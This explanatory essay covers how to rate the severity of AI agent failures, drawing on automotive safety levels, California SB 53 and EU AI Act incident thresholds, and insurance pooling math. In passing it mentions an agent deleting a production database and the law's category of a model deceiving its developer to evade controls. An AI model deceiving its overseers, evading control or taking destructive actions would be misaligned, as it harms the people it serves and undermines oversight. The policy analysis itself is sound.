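If any rating is zero, the standard normally requires no special safety level. Otherwise, the sum of the three ratings gives the level listed in the standard's table. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest; 9 means C, 8 means B, and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A fault that could kill, in a common situation that few drivers could control, scores 3 + 4 + 3 and gets level D. If the same fault could cause only light or moderate injuries, the total drops to 8 and the level to B. For random hardware failures, a typical target is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at level D and fewer than one per 10 million hours at level B.

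The engineers rate how bad a failure would be without considering how often the part fails. The rating then determines how rare failures have to be. Owners of agents could likewise rate a task before they look at the model's test scores. An agent that can delete a production database in nine seconds would get the worst rating for controllability, because nobody can react in time.

The severity classes are too coarse to distinguish among the largest losses. S3 covers both a crash that kills one person and one that kills twenty, and the standard rates a hazard in a single vehicle without accounting for the same fault occurring in a million vehicles at once. Companies that run many agents on one model would also need something like an F–N line.

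### Where the law draws the line

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

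OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but doesn't mention serious injuries in it.

California's definition depends on how the damage is caused as much as on its size. Suppose an agent with permission to deploy code misunderstands a request and causes $2 billion of damage, twice the threshold. The loss would probably still fall outside the definition, because the agent didn't help with a weapon, attack anyone or escape control, and a person who made the same honest mistake wouldn't be guilty of theft.

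California's law also sets a threshold for severity but doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material." By contrast, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people, almost the same number California uses, as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. New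 York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically in their laws.

Most near misses therefore go unreported. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, a state official said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports should cover surprising events and safety failures before anyone is hurt, since the public will hear about a billion-dollar disaster anyway. A state spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Both positions are reasonable, but a brief report takes little effort, and a threshold this high will produce almost no data on how severity is changing.

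The threshold may soon change. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). These were still proposals as of early December.

The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

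- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets the definition, which sets no minimum monetary value for property damage. It covers honest mistakes as well as attacks. But it still requires harm, so it too leaves out near misses. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the European Commission begin enforcing that duty a year later. A separate duty covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the agreed delay to the high-risk rules postpones much of its practical effect.

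### Why insurers charge more for variable losses

Insurers draw their lines according to what they can afford to pay. Their premium has to cover the expected loss and also the cost of the capital they hold for bad years:

premium ≈ expected loss + cost of capital × (loss in a very bad year − expected loss)

EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The two agents described earlier have the same expected loss of $1 million a year, one from 100,000 mistakes at $10 each and the other from an average of one $1 million mistake. If mistakes are independent, losses in a 1-in-200 year are about $1,008,000 for the first agent and $4 million for the second, so the insurer needs about $8,000 of capital beyond the expected loss for the first and $3 million for the second. If capital costs 10% a year, the premiums are about $1,001,000 and $1.3 million,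 before the insurer's other expenses.

Pooling normally removes most of this difference. If an insurer covers 100 agents of the second kind and their failures are independent, a 1-in-200 year costs about $127 million, compared with an expected $100 million. The extra capital per agent falls from $3 million to about $270,000, and the premium falls to about $1,027,000. If all 100 agents share a model and always fail together, pooling doesn't reduce the extra capital, which stays at $3 million per agent.

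Very heavy tails also defeat pooling, even when failures are independent. For *n* similar policies with Pareto losses, the capital per policy needed to survive a very bad year changes roughly in proportion to

*n*^(1/α − 1)

where α is the tail index. At α = 1.5, pooling 100 policies cuts the capital per policy by almost 80%. At α = 1 it makes no difference, and at α = 0.7 each policy needs about seven times as much capital as it would alone, because one claim can outweigh all the others.

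A maximum payout per policy limits the largest claim, but ten thousand policies with a $1 million limit can still cost $10 billion if one faulty model update triggers them all. Insurers therefore also exclude certain causes of loss. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding, for now, losses from a failure of the underlying model, because customers can't prevent those losses and they could hit every customer at once.

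Such an exclusion is hard to apply. After an agent sends a wrong payment, the insurer must work out whether the model made the error or the customer configured the agent badly, which may be impossible without detailed logs. The wording can also determine whether a mass failure counts as one loss or thousands, and so how much the insurer owes. After the attack on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars in insurance depended on whether the destruction of the two towers counted as one event or two.

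Many exclusions in use are broader. Since January 2026, standard wording has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved over 80% of filed AI exclusion forms. The standard definition covers any trained system that can create content, so it covers both a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that moves money, even though the difference in their authority matters most for severity. Specialist policies fill some of the gap, but their limits reach only about $50 million, a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest users will need.

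Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited coverage for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion, such as a failure at a major provider, and almost none above that amount. They write elsewhere that losses in the low tens of billions would already strain private insurers. Their figure is 50 times California's threshold because it has a different purpose, which is to estimate how much the industry could pay.

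Above the line, they look to governments and to arrangements like the American one for nuclear accidents. Under that arrangement, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout proposes requiring frontier AI developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a mutual insurer they own. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters, which would give it a financial reason to inspect their safety measures.
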